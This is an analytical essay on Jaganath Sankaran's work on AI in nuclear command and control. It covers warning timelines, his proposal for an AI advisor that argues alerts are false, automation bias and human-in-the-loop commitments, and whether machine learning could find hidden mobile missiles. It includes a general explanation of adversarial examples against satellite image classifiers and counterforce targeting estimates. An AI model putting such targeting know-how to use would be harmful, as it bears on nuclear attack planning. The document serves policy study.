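# Jaganath Sankaran on AI, Nuclear Command and Control, and Strategic Stability

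## Sankaran's career and the nuclear problems he studies

Jaganath Sankaran studies how new weapons and sensors change the risk of nuclear war. He started out as a missile scientist in India and now teaches at the University of Texas at Austin, whose spring 2026 roster, *Lyndon B. Johnson School of Public Affairs Faculty*, lists him as an associate professor. He is also a nonresident fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington.

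Sankaran has written little about artificial intelligence, but that work deserves attention because he approaches the subject from missile and satellite engineering, and because the subject has become practical. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that his command was bringing AI into nuclear command and control to "accelerate human decision-making", as the philanthropic foundation Carnegie Corporation of New York reported in *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025). Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use.

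Sankaran earned a degree in mechanical engineering in 2003 and spent the first four years of his career at the Indian government's Defense R&D Organization. He told The Daily Texan, the student newspaper in Austin, that one project there raised political questions he wanted to pursue. His boss replied, "Scientists don't ask the why questions, we ask the how questions," and suggested he go somewhere else to ask them. He went to the University of Maryland, where he completed a doctorate in 2012 with a dissertation on space security, according to his author page at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

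According to Brookings, Sankaran then held fellowships at the RAND Corporation, Harvard's Belfer Center and Los Alamos National Laboratory, took a research post at Maryland and moved to Texas. His biography at the university's Asia Policy Program lists visiting posts at the Congressional Budget Office, a US Air Force graduate school, Tsinghua University in Beijing and a defense institute in Tokyo. He has also served on National Academies of Sciences and American Physical Society study groups that examined missile defense and strategic stability. He has worked inside the defense establishments of two nuclear-armed states and held a visiting post at a university in a third.

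### From a missile launch to a president's decision

His arguments about AI assume some knowledge of what happens in the half hour after a missile launch. In the American system, satellites with infrared sensors give the first warning. They can detect the hot exhaust of a missile's engines within about a minute of launch. Computers on the ground then work out where the missile started, which way it is heading and roughly where it could land. The engines burn only for the first few minutes of flight, and once they stop, these satellites can no longer detect the missile.

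The data go to NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command, a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado. Officers there decide whether the signal is real and whether the missile threatens North America, since most launches worldwide are tests or space rockets. Computers do much of the sorting. Automation and basic AI have been part of nuclear weapons systems for decades, as Rautenbach points out in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (2022).

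The officers then wait for a second kind of sensor. Large radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere detect the missile once it climbs above their horizon, roughly ten minutes after a launch from Russia. The radars track the objects in flight and give a better estimate of how many there are and where they will land. The rule that both infrared satellites and ground radars must confirm an attack is called dual phenomenology. It guards against false alarms because the two kinds of sensor detect different physical signals. Sunlight glinting off high cloud may look like a rocket to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. If each system gave a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and the alarms had no common cause, they would coincide on one day in a million. They could coincide more often if they shared a cause, such as a fault in a computer that handles both streams of data.

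If the threat looks real, a conference call connects the president with the secretary of defense, senior officers and the head of Strategic Command, who sets out the options for a response. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Advisers may object but cannot veto the order. Once the president chooses an option and proves his or her identity with a code, a command center sends the order to the crews, who check it and launch.

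Flight time limits how much of this can happen before the warheads arrive. A land-based missile takes about 30 to 35 minutes to travel between Russia and the United States, while one launched from a submarine close to the coast may take about 8. In a 30-minute flight, if radar confirms the attack at minute 12 and gathering the president and advisers takes another 3 minutes, 15 minutes remain. Crews need perhaps 5 of those to receive the order, verify it and get their missiles clear, which leaves the president about 10 minutes to decide. An 8-minute flight is too short for these steps. These figures are rough, and every step might take longer in a real crisis.

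The hurry comes from launch under attack, the option of firing land-based missiles after an attack is confirmed but before the incoming warheads land. American land-based missiles sit in silos whose positions Russia knows, so a president who waits may lose them. But launching before the warheads land means relying on the sensors being right, and no one can recall a missile in flight. Submarines at sea do not pose this dilemma, because an enemy cannot destroy them in a first strike without finding them.

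### Why surviving weapons deter, and what happens when they seem at risk

A country's second-strike force consists of the weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. In *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense* (2025), Sankaran describes how this idea became central to the Cold War standoff. Each superpower needed very high confidence that it could absorb a nuclear first strike and still respond with overwhelming force. With that confidence, neither would feel driven to start a nuclear war just because it feared annihilation if it waited. Strategic stability is the wider condition in which no nuclear state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race to build more weapons.

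Counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command systems, threatens a country's ability to retaliate. Small improvements in counterforce cause so much alarm because they can greatly reduce the number of weapons that survive. If a country has 400 missiles, an attack that destroys 90 percent of them leaves 40 for retaliation, while one that destroys 99 percent leaves 4, a tenfold reduction from nine percentage points of extra effectiveness. Doubt about an attack's effectiveness favors the defender. An attacker who expects to destroy 99 percent of the missiles but destroys only 95 percent faces 20 instead of 4, and has no way to rehearse the attack beforehand.

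Either side can feel pressure to strike first. A government that thinks it could destroy nearly all of its enemy's weapons may be tempted to try if war already looks likely. If the enemy suspects this, it has reason to fire before it loses those weapons. This can happen even if neither government wants a war. The enemy may also fear a capability that the other side doesn't have, a possibility that recurs in much of Sankaran's work.

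His main historical evidence for it comes from the 1960s, when the Soviet Union was building an early missile defense. Pentagon planners sized American forces against a defense "greater than expected", meaning better than even the high end of US intelligence estimates. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said in 1967 that the evidence did not make much difference, since planners had to assume that a limited defense might one day become a highly capable one. The following year John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, told senators that the United States had acquired missiles with several separately aimed warheads to stay ahead of whatever the Soviets might do. According to Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, whom Sankaran cites, by the late 1960s the American arsenal could destroy half of the Soviet population and 80 percent of Soviet industry, while the Pentagon's standard for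 deterrence was 20 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry.

The Pentagon also had other reasons to want multiple warheads, such as covering more targets with the same number of missiles, so the episode does not prove that fear of a Soviet breakthrough caused the whole build-up. McNamara's remark is the strongest evidence in the account because in it the official responsible for American forces openly planned against a system that no one had built.

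Specialists disagree about whether more recent technology has had a comparable effect. Zia Mian and Alexander Glaser, who direct Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security, told Carnegie Corporation of New York that there is little evidence of any nuclear-armed state significantly changing its strategy because of innovations of the past decade. They see mostly newer versions of old platforms, along with budgets and claims that assume future technology. Daniel Kroth of the University of California, Berkeley, said in the same set of interviews that researchers have paid much less attention to how leaders perceive new technologies than to their concrete effects. Sankaran's account of the 1960s gives some support to Kroth's concern, because fear of a system changed procurement well before the system worked, but it does not refute Mian and Glaser. Showing that AI has the same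 effect would require the planning documents and budget arguments of today's nuclear states, and much of that material is secret.

### The book, the space project and the place of AI

In his first book, *Bombing to Provoke* (2024), Sankaran argues that rockets, missiles and drones coerce less through the damage they do than by frightening governments into diverting large military resources to stopping them and away from more important missions. His cases include the Second World War, the 1991 Gulf War and the Houthi missile campaign against Saudi Arabia. In all of them these weapons carried conventional explosives, so the book is evidence of how he thinks about leaders under threat but only an analogy for a nuclear alert.

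His current project is about nuclear weapons used in space. Sankaran and Patricia Jaworek of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit in Washington, plan to model what nuclear detonations would do to satellite constellations and to critical infrastructure on the ground, and then trace the economic and political consequences. In September 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York awarded $390,000 to the University of Texas at Austin and the Nuclear Threat Initiative for the project, one of seven awards described in *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2025). The published description does not mention AI.

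The project's concern has a precedent in Starfish Prime, a 1962 test in which the United States detonated a nuclear device 250 miles above the Pacific. The explosion damaged or destroyed about a third of the satellites then in low Earth orbit, according to the space magazine Supercluster. Few satellites were in orbit at the time, but by April 2024 SpaceX alone had more than 5,800 working communication satellites, according to Fetter and Sankaran's *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024). US intelligence officials believe that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon to be based in space. According to a report covered by SpaceNews, Russia could conclude, after watching commercial satellites help Ukraine, that a single detonation in low orbit would be its most effective limited use of a nuclear weapon.

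The project is also relevant to the warning sequence. The US military has only a few satellites for early warning and for carrying nuclear orders, mostly in very high orbits. Fetter and Sankaran expect that large constellations in low orbit could replace them. This would make nuclear command and control harder to disable, because an attacker would have to destroy many satellites one at a time. But a nuclear detonation could cripple many at once, so the new modeling should help test this forecast, one of the more hopeful in Sankaran's earlier work.

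Most of Sankaran's other writing addresses a few questions. He has written most often about whether missile defenses work and how rivals react if they believe the defenses might work. His writing on this subject includes a 2015 RAND study of American interceptors in Europe, a 2017 article with Bryan Fearey on a US system in South Korea, an article with Fetter on defending the United States against North Korean missiles, and a 2023 essay in the magazine Arms Control Today, *The Delusions and Dangers of Missile Defense*. He has also examined what an attacker would gain by destroying satellites, whether Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons can do what Pakistan wants them to do, and why air power falls short for states that rely on it. His most recent article on air power covers the failure of Russia's air force over Ukraine, and the Strauss Center summarized it in *Faculty Affiliate Jaganath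 Sankaran Publishes on the Failures of Russian Aerospace Forces* (2024).

Very little of this work is about AI. He wrote one short essay on it, *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (2019), published on the national-security website War on the Rocks, and his 2024 article with Steve Fetter, a University of Maryland scholar, covers machine learning as one of five technologies. The LBJ School of Public Affairs' *LBJ Faculty Experts Guide* lists his fields as arms control, nuclear security and weapons procurement, among others, but not AI. His latest article on nuclear stability appears to be the one on missile defense from May 2025. Readers have to infer his view of AI from the 2019 and 2024 pieces and from how he reasons about older technologies.

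## Should AI help leaders judge a nuclear alert?

In his 2019 essay, Sankaran proposed an AI program for use during nuclear alerts that would present leaders with arguments that no attack is happening. He built on a RAND survey in which experts foresaw AI one day acting as a "trusted advisor" to nuclear commanders, and he wanted that advisor to counsel restraint. Most proposals for AI in nuclear command and control aim instead to give leaders faster or fuller information.

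### The two kinds of stress

According to Sankaran, people in the nuclear chain of command face two kinds of stress. One comes from too much information, too little time and general chaos, and the other from the fear of causing death on an immense scale, perhaps by mistake. He argues that computers have relieved the overload for decades but have done little to ease the fear.

His history begins with SAGE, an air-defense computer network that the United States started building in the early 1950s at about three times the cost of the Manhattan Project. At each of 24 command centers, an IBM mainframe sorted radar data on approaching Soviet bombers and helped direct aircraft and missiles against them. Intercontinental missiles then made the network nearly useless, because it could not stop them, and they could destroy its command centers before the first bomber crossed the Arctic Circle. A Pentagon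 task force concluded that nuclear weapons had advanced faster than the means of commanding them. It recommended a centralized system under stronger civilian oversight, with the computers, satellites and radars that NORAD came to rely on. Hays (2026) recounts in *On the Precipice* that early-warning radars also filtered cluttered echoes automatically, and that by the 1970s satellite systems could distinguish a missile's exhaust from the background.

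NORAD eases overload by dividing up the work, so that the president hears an assessment instead of raw signals. Sankaran expects further AI to make this process only slightly faster and better. He also sees a drawback to it, and quotes the physicist Richard Garwin to describe it: the decision-maker's role becomes "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems". This gives little help to a president who suspects that the claim is wrong.

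In two cases from 1983, officers themselves doubted the signs of danger. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty when his country's warning satellites reported incoming American missiles, decided that the system was wrong and reported a false alarm. He later said he had a gut feeling, but he also reasoned that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." During a NATO exercise that simulated nuclear war, the American general Leonard Perroots learned that some Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert, and he recommended against raising American readiness in response. A presidential intelligence board later called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed."

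Sankaran treats Petrov and Perroots as examples of the same virtue, but they faced different problems. Petrov had to judge whether the missiles reported by a sensor alarm existed, while Perroots had to judge why Soviet forces really were going on alert. Checking the sensors would not have helped Perroots. The board's report also credits his instinct rather than a considered fear of accidental war, so his case is weak evidence for the moral stress that the essay is about, and Petrov's fits the argument much better.

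Sankaran proposes an AI program that would examine an alert from "other diverse perspectives" as well as the technical one. It would also present people who are under great pressure to believe the alert with the case that it is false. Its designers should train it on past false alarms and warning-system failures, which would give it benchmarks for testing a new alert quickly. Sankaran does not promise that this would make a quick launch safe. He quotes Fred Iklé, a former Pentagon official, who said that anyone claiming to have designed a totally reliable and safe launch-on-warning posture "is a fool".

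### What past false alarms can teach a program

The historical record contains false alarms of nuclear missile attack but no real one, so every officer who dismissed such an alert was right. A program that labeled every alert false would score perfectly on this record but would be worthless, because it would also dismiss a real attack. Designers of an AI program for judging alerts could use the record to measure how often it recognized a false alarm, but not how often it would dismiss a real attack. Simulated attacks could help them estimate the second rate, but only for the kinds of attack they had thought of.

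The gap matters less for narrower questions. Militaries have watched thousands of real rocket launches, so a program can learn to recognize a missile in infrared sensor data. But it has no comparable record for learning whether a missile launch is the start of a war.

To illustrate what the program's verdicts would mean, suppose it judges 100,000 alerts, of which 1 in 1,000 is a real attack. Suppose also that it recognizes 99 percent of false alerts and wrongly dismisses 5 percent of real attacks. All three rates are invented, and the total is chosen only so that the counts are whole numbers.

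| | Program labels it "false" | Program labels it "not false" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 98,901 | 999 | 99,900 |
| Real attacks | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Chance that the alert is an attack | 0.005% | 8.7% | 0.1% |

A verdict of "false" cuts the chance of an attack from 0.1 percent to 0.005 percent. A verdict of "not false" raises it to about 8.7 percent, so the alert is still false about ten times out of eleven. But a president may well take that second verdict as confirmation of an attack, because a program built to find false alarms did not identify this as one. The program would then add to the fear it was supposed to relieve. Having it report only when it finds evidence of a false alarm would not help, because everyone in the room would understand what the lack of a report meant.

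The starting odds matter as much as the program's quality. In a severe crisis, perhaps 1 alert in 10 would be real. The same program's answer of "not false" would then mean a 91 percent chance of attack, and "false" would mean about a 0.6 percent chance. Leaders therefore have to judge how likely an attack was before they can interpret the verdict, and that judgment is political. Petrov's remark about five missiles was such a judgment. An enemy that knew the rule for judging alerts could also open with a strike small enough to look like an error.

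Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on technology and security, uses a historical example to show how a program could err in the other direction. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then displayed a Soviet attack. In Lin (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, he argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have read the tape as real, because a realistic tape contains the same data a real attack would produce. Recognizing the mistake required looking outside those data. This counts against AI that only combines sensor readings, but less clearly against Sankaran's idea, since he wanted evidence from beyond the sensors. A program might have caught the mistake if it compared the display with direct reports from each radar, but it would not have if it received its data through the faulty computer.

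The best argument for his proposal is that one of the two possible errors is worse than the other. If an American president wrongly dismisses a real attack, the country may lose its land-based missiles, but submarines at sea can still retaliate. If the president wrongly accepts a false alarm and launches, a nuclear war starts. A program that leans toward "false" is therefore a reasonable choice for a state with a secure second-strike force, but a worse one for a state whose weapons an enemy could mostly destroy on the ground. Lin points out more generally that nobody can assess AI in nuclear command without considering the forces being commanded. He notes that retiring silo-based missiles would remove the need to launch them on warning.

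### Fewer minutes after radar confirmation

Fetter and Sankaran later calculated how much a boost-glide vehicle would shorten the time for judging an alert. A rocket launches this hypersonic weapon, which then glides and maneuvers through the upper atmosphere. It flies much lower than a ballistic warhead, so it stays below a ground radar's horizon for longer. They considered an attack from the Russian missile base at Dombarovsky on the American one at Minot, North Dakota, a path that passes almost directly over the US radar at Thule in Greenland. Radar would detect the glide vehicle 9 minutes later than a ballistic warhead, and the vehicle would arrive 3 minutes earlier. The president must order a launch at least 9 minutes before impact for all the US missiles to escape. That would leave 2 minutes to decide after radar confirmation, or less on other routes, compared with 14 minutes for a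 ballistic attack.

The time between launch and the deadline for a decision shrinks far less. For a range of 8,500 kilometers, the article gives flight times of 31 minutes for a ballistic warhead and 28 for a glide vehicle. If the deadline falls 9 minutes before impact, the president has 22 minutes with the warhead and 19 with the glide vehicle. Satellites would detect the launch in both cases. With a glide vehicle, the president would still have time to think, but would have only infrared evidence for nearly all of it.

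This is why *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), an unsigned guest commentary in AI Frontiers, overstates a sound concern. It warns that glide vehicles get much closer to their targets before anyone detects them, which cuts the time for a decision to under ten minutes. That is true of detection by ground radar, but satellites can follow both the rocket's exhaust and the heat of the vehicle as it glides. Faster software could not restore the lost minutes either, because it cannot extend a radar's range beyond the horizon.

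Fetter and Sankaran doubt that the shorter time would matter much. To threaten most of America's 400 missile silos, Russia or perhaps China would need hundreds of intercontinental-range glide vehicles. If either built such a force, the United States could stop requiring radar confirmation and instead use one satellite system to detect the launch and a second to confirm it by detecting the glide. They suggest that this might give sufficient confidence because the two infrared signals are different enough.

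Their suggestion would relax dual phenomenology. It is plausible because a glint of sunlight, unlike a missile, would not follow a path toward North Dakota. But if a single AI program processed both sets of satellite data, the two systems could fail together. A country that adopted the suggestion would therefore have good reason to keep the software separate as well as the satellites.

### What others want from AI in warning

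Paul Scharre and Michael Depp see wider benefits than Sankaran did. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), the Center for a New American Security's summary of their article, lists better early warning and detection and a more resilient second-strike force. They argue that both would strengthen deterrence if the design combines the speed of machines with the flexibility of human judgment.

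More recent proposals offer specific ways to realize this hope. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) gives the clearest list. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was a missile. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest a sensor is broken. The Pentagon is also looking for AI that can reduce confusion in missile defense, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck 2026).

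These tools are also meant to catch false alarms, as Sankaran wants, but their answers can be checked. Engineers can test whether an object was a missile or a sensor was broken, and they have plenty of data to test against. That makes the tools easier to trust than a program that produces arguments about whether a war has begun. But they would have been less useful to Perroots, and Agahi warns that AI may lack the political and military context needed to tell a launch from a threat.

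Lin offers criteria for sorting safer uses from riskier ones. A use of AI carries less risk if:

- mistakes cost little
- industry is developing something similar
- people have time to review the output
- designers can check the output against a known truth
- the rest of the system works without it
- some independent means exists to limit the damage when it fails

Sankaran's program does badly on most of Lin's criteria. The stakes are extremely high, time is short, no commercial product resembles it, and there is no data from a real attack. It does well on separability, because the warning system already works without it. Lin also singles out judging intent as a poor task for AI, and the program would have to judge intent whenever the missiles were real.

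John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, worries more about how AI programs connect than about any single program. Shanahan (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes how an error in one model could spread through linked systems and grow. Even software outside nuclear command, such as programs that sort drone footage or draft intelligence summaries, can shape what a president believes about an enemy, and the president may not know that AI played any part. Shanahan judged the large language models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, but he favors using AI in warhead design and weapon safety, where people have time to check its work.

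Shanahan and Hays both fear automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. Shanahan expects it to be worst under the stress and ambiguity of a crisis. Hays puts crisis advice in his highest risk category when people treat it as authoritative under time pressure, and they could easily treat a verdict that an alert is "not false" that way.

The AI Frontiers commentary takes nearly the opposite view of leaders. It argues that politicians are confident in their own judgment and would neither hand a machine the most important decision of their lives nor blindly follow its advice. Authoritarian rulers, it adds, would be even less willing to do so. Researchers found no project on nuclear decisions in more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military. Lin agrees that no one has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch.

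This argument is persuasive about who gives the order, but less so about how much AI would influence that person. A president may be confident about a court nomination after weeks of argument, but much less confident about an infrared signal they cannot inspect. The commentary offers no evidence on how leaders treat machine advice in a ten-minute emergency, and Lin and Shanahan offer none from a real nuclear alert. Petrov overruled his system, but one officer's decision is weak evidence of what others would do.

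### Human control when a machine frames the choice

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on the easier question when they met in Lima in November 2024, affirming that humans, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is nonbinding, as Shanahan notes. He also points out that an early draft of a US-sponsored declaration on military AI included a promise of human control over nuclear use, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

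American law and policy go somewhat further. Section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025, as quoted by Hays, states that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. Strategic Command promises to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or carrying out the decision. But Lin finds it unclear whether such commitments cover the assessment of warning data. He imagines a fully automated chain from satellites and radars to a confident recommendation to the president. A human would still decide, so the promise would technically hold, but that person would know only what the machine had supplied. Garwin's complaint about the existing system would then apply more strongly.

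Analysts disagree about how far AI has entered this chain, partly because they count different things. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Mishra and Reiner described narrow AI as long established in those systems in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), published the same month. They count both rule-based programs that identify launches and Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 sensors. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit decision to put AI at the critical decision points.

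Scharre and Depp (2026) found in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that, by June, nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some nuclear work continued, such as on cybersecurity for nuclear communications. They described nuclear states' progress toward agreeing on human control as modest. The Nuclear Threat Initiative was more alarmed in its September 2026 paper, *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, which describes AI integration as under way without adequate safeguards and calls for reviews in every nuclear-armed state.

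In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold one another to it. He worries that commanders will choose from options generated by algorithms and overlook better ones that the algorithms left out. In July 2026, Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome urging governments to act. Kimball suggests that governments discuss automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command*, published in November 2026, also calls for turning the principle into operational safeguards.

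Sankaran's proposal would give the president a case against the alert. This would also frame the choice, but toward restraint. How much control the president kept would depend on whether the program gave a bare verdict or a specific objection. The president would be tempted to defer to a bare verdict, and could not weigh it without knowing the program's miss rate, which nobody can measure. If the program instead reported that both warnings had passed through the same computer, or that a training exercise was running, an officer could check by telephone.

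## Can AI find hidden missiles and submarines?

AI could also weaken deterrence by helping one country find the weapons that another hides for retaliation. Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases and hide in the countryside. Both countries, like the United States, also keep many warheads on submarines. In their 2024 article, Fetter and Sankaran examine whether machine learning and other new technologies could expose these forces. They conclude that a capable and determined country could probably keep its forces hidden, but may not feel safe enough to stop building more weapons.

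### The case that hiding is getting harder

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argued in 2017 that a "new era of counterforce" had begun. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their Belfer Center summary for policymakers, they write that states protect nuclear weapons by hardening them in silos, hiding them and building more than an enemy could destroy. More accurate weapons make hardening less effective, better sensors make hiding more difficult, and cuts since the Cold War have removed much of the surplus. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017.

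Fetter and Sankaran expect accuracy to improve further. They see navigation as the most promising military use of quantum sensors, which measure motion and magnetic fields by detecting how these disturb atoms and electrons. Within 10 to 20 years, such sensors might guide maneuvering warheads to within a few meters of a target without satellite signals. A warhead that lands ten times closer needs a thousandth of the explosive power to destroy the same silo. An attack on American silos with such small weapons might kill 10,000 to 40,000 people, compared with 1 million to 7 million with current warheads, and leaders might find such an attack easier to contemplate. A full counterforce attack would still kill several million, because bomber bases and buried command posts would require large warheads.

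During the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press think such missiles would be easier to find now, with radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster processing. In a later paper, *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), Press gives AI a larger role because it can pick out concealed and moving targets from background noise. Skeptics object that an enemy could fool the algorithms. Press replies that this was true of early algorithms, but that machine learning is designed to find faint patterns in noise and will improve with more data and faster processors.

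Press also has a good argument against critics, who he says tend to test one sensor at a time and conclude that it cannot do the job. American crews hunting Soviet submarines combined many sensors. They spent years in peacetime learning the submarines' routes, habits and communications, placed sensors where the routes narrowed, and practiced following the boats. At times they trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and the Soviet Union often did not know which side was ahead. A hunt for missile trucks could follow the same plan with different sensors.

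Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI will undo deterrence, but they explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 how it might help find hidden weapons. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives an enemy pictures for training a program to recognize them. If the program narrowed down where the launchers might be, the enemy would have a smaller area to search and bombard.

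### Seeing through cloud and darkness

In Fetter and Sankaran's account, an attacker must observe a launcher, identify it, track it and strike it before it gets away. The launcher survives if any step fails. If each step works 90 percent of the time, the attacker destroys about 66 of 100 launchers. If each works 99 percent of the time, it destroys 96, and the remaining 4 can still fire at the attacker's cities.

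Optical satellites can see a typical place on land only about 30 percent of the time, because of darkness and cloud. Fetter and Sankaran checked 2021 weather records for two submarine bases and two bomber bases in the United States. A satellite could have seen all four at once in 64 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 0.7 percent. That is close to the 0.8 percent expected if each site were visible 30 percent of the time, independently of the others.

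Radar works at night and through cloud. A synthetic aperture radar combines echoes gathered along a satellite's path to produce images as detailed as those from a much larger antenna. Another radar mode detects moving vehicles by the slight shift their motion causes in the echo's frequency, but it cannot detect a parked launcher. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. They could have imaged a given area at one-meter resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have required 88 satellites, with each additional satellite costing about $1 billion.

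The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, with resolution as fine as 0.25 meters. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of such satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently. They are much cheaper than large radar satellites, but each surveys only about a hundredth as much ground. A hundred of them would cost $500 million to $1 billion, so the cost of surveying a given area has fallen by at most half, before adjusting for inflation. The bigger improvement is that a hundred satellites spread around their orbits pass over the same road far more often than one does, which matters a great deal when the target is a moving truck.

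Better observation can be dangerous even if the later steps fail. Satellites might detect crews preparing to move launchers out of a base, and an enemy that expected war might then attack before the launchers left. But the same satellites would make arms control agreements easier to verify, and could discourage worst-case guesses like those behind American planning in the 1960s.

### Teaching a program to recognize a launcher

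Analysts can then use machine learning to look for launchers in all these images. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as satellite images, into categories. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections start random. During training, the network classifies labeled images, and an algorithm calculates how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts its strength slightly. After enough repetitions, the network can usually sort new images. AlexNet, an influential early network, went through 1.28 million training images 90 times. No military is likely to have nearly that many pictures of Chinese launchers, especially camouflaged ones in wartime.

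Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2021 press report of a US Air Force experiment that illustrates the danger of narrow training data. The AI program learned from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from a sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. It was right 25 percent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 percent. Training on more angles might well have raised its accuracy. The overestimate is more worrying, because a commander who trusted it would expect to miss 10 launchers out of 100 and might miss 75.

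An enemy could also cause errors on purpose with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a classifier mislabels them. The changes are sometimes too small for a person to notice. Researchers have done this with physical objects too, such as stop signs altered to fool automated cars. An alteration designed to fool one network often fools networks built by other teams, probably because models trained for the same task rely on similar features. Without a copy of an American classifier, Chinese engineers could therefore train a substitute, find alterations that fool it and apply them to real launchers.

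This argument is weaker for satellites than for the systems in the experiments. Researchers who fooled models they could not inspect still saw which labels the models assigned, and used those labels to build their substitutes. China could not submit pictures to a secret American program and see the labels. Launcher crews also cannot edit the image. They can change only the launcher and its surroundings, and the change has to work from many angles and against radar. But defending a classifier is also difficult. In 2020, researchers defeated 13 proposed defenses against adversarial examples, and Fetter and Sankaran report that neither side has found a method that always works.

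Ordinary disguise may be more reliable. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile whose vehicle looked exactly like a common semi-truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. No classifier can tell two identical trucks apart by appearance. It would need other evidence, such as an escort, radio traffic or earlier visits to a missile base, which years of peacetime observation might provide. The defender could respond by deploying hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one, and generative AI could make their signals hard to distinguish from authentic ones.

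Countries may also save some tricks for wartime, so an attacker cannot be sure that a program trained on peacetime exercises will still work. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the software of the American Patriot defense system. Engineers needed 11 software changes to fix the problem, but a country launching a nuclear first strike would have no time for repairs.

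Even without deception, ordinary traffic creates false targets. Fetter and Sankaran write that a classifier that mistook other vehicles for launchers only 0.01 percent of the time could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. They do not state how many vehicles they assume, but at that error rate, their figure requires searching about a million other vehicles per launcher.

| Other vehicles searched per launcher | False targets at 1% error | At 0.01% error | At 0.0001% error |
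|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |

Searching a whole country might involve a million vehicles per launcher, but searching the roads around a known base would involve far fewer. If satellites followed a launcher continuously from its garage, the classifier would not have to pick it out of traffic. The figure is therefore strong evidence that a lost launcher would be hard to find, but weak evidence that a launcher would be hard to track from the start. A more cautious classifier would produce fewer false targets but miss more real launchers.

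### Hitting a target that can move

Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and cruise missiles would take hours to reach targets deep inside Russia or China. During a 30-minute missile flight, a launcher traveling at 60 kilometers an hour could move 30 kilometers in either direction along a road. If roads led everywhere, it could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometers.

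An attacker could bombard every place the launcher might have reached. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take several to a dozen nuclear warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that could use several roads or drive off them. A hundred launchers could require up to 1,200 warheads in the first case and several thousand in the second. Each false target would use up as many warheads as a real launcher.

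Winter-Levy suggests that AI could shrink the area to attack by orders of magnitude. That could happen if the main uncertainty is where the launcher was when the attacker fired, but even perfect tracking up to that moment does not reveal where the launcher will be half an hour later. A program that had learned the crews' habits might predict their route, at least until they changed it. A shorter missile flight would help the attacker more. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) points out that a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometers in 10 minutes. In the example above, that would cut the area to about 310 square kilometers, but only for targets within 2,000 kilometers of a submarine.

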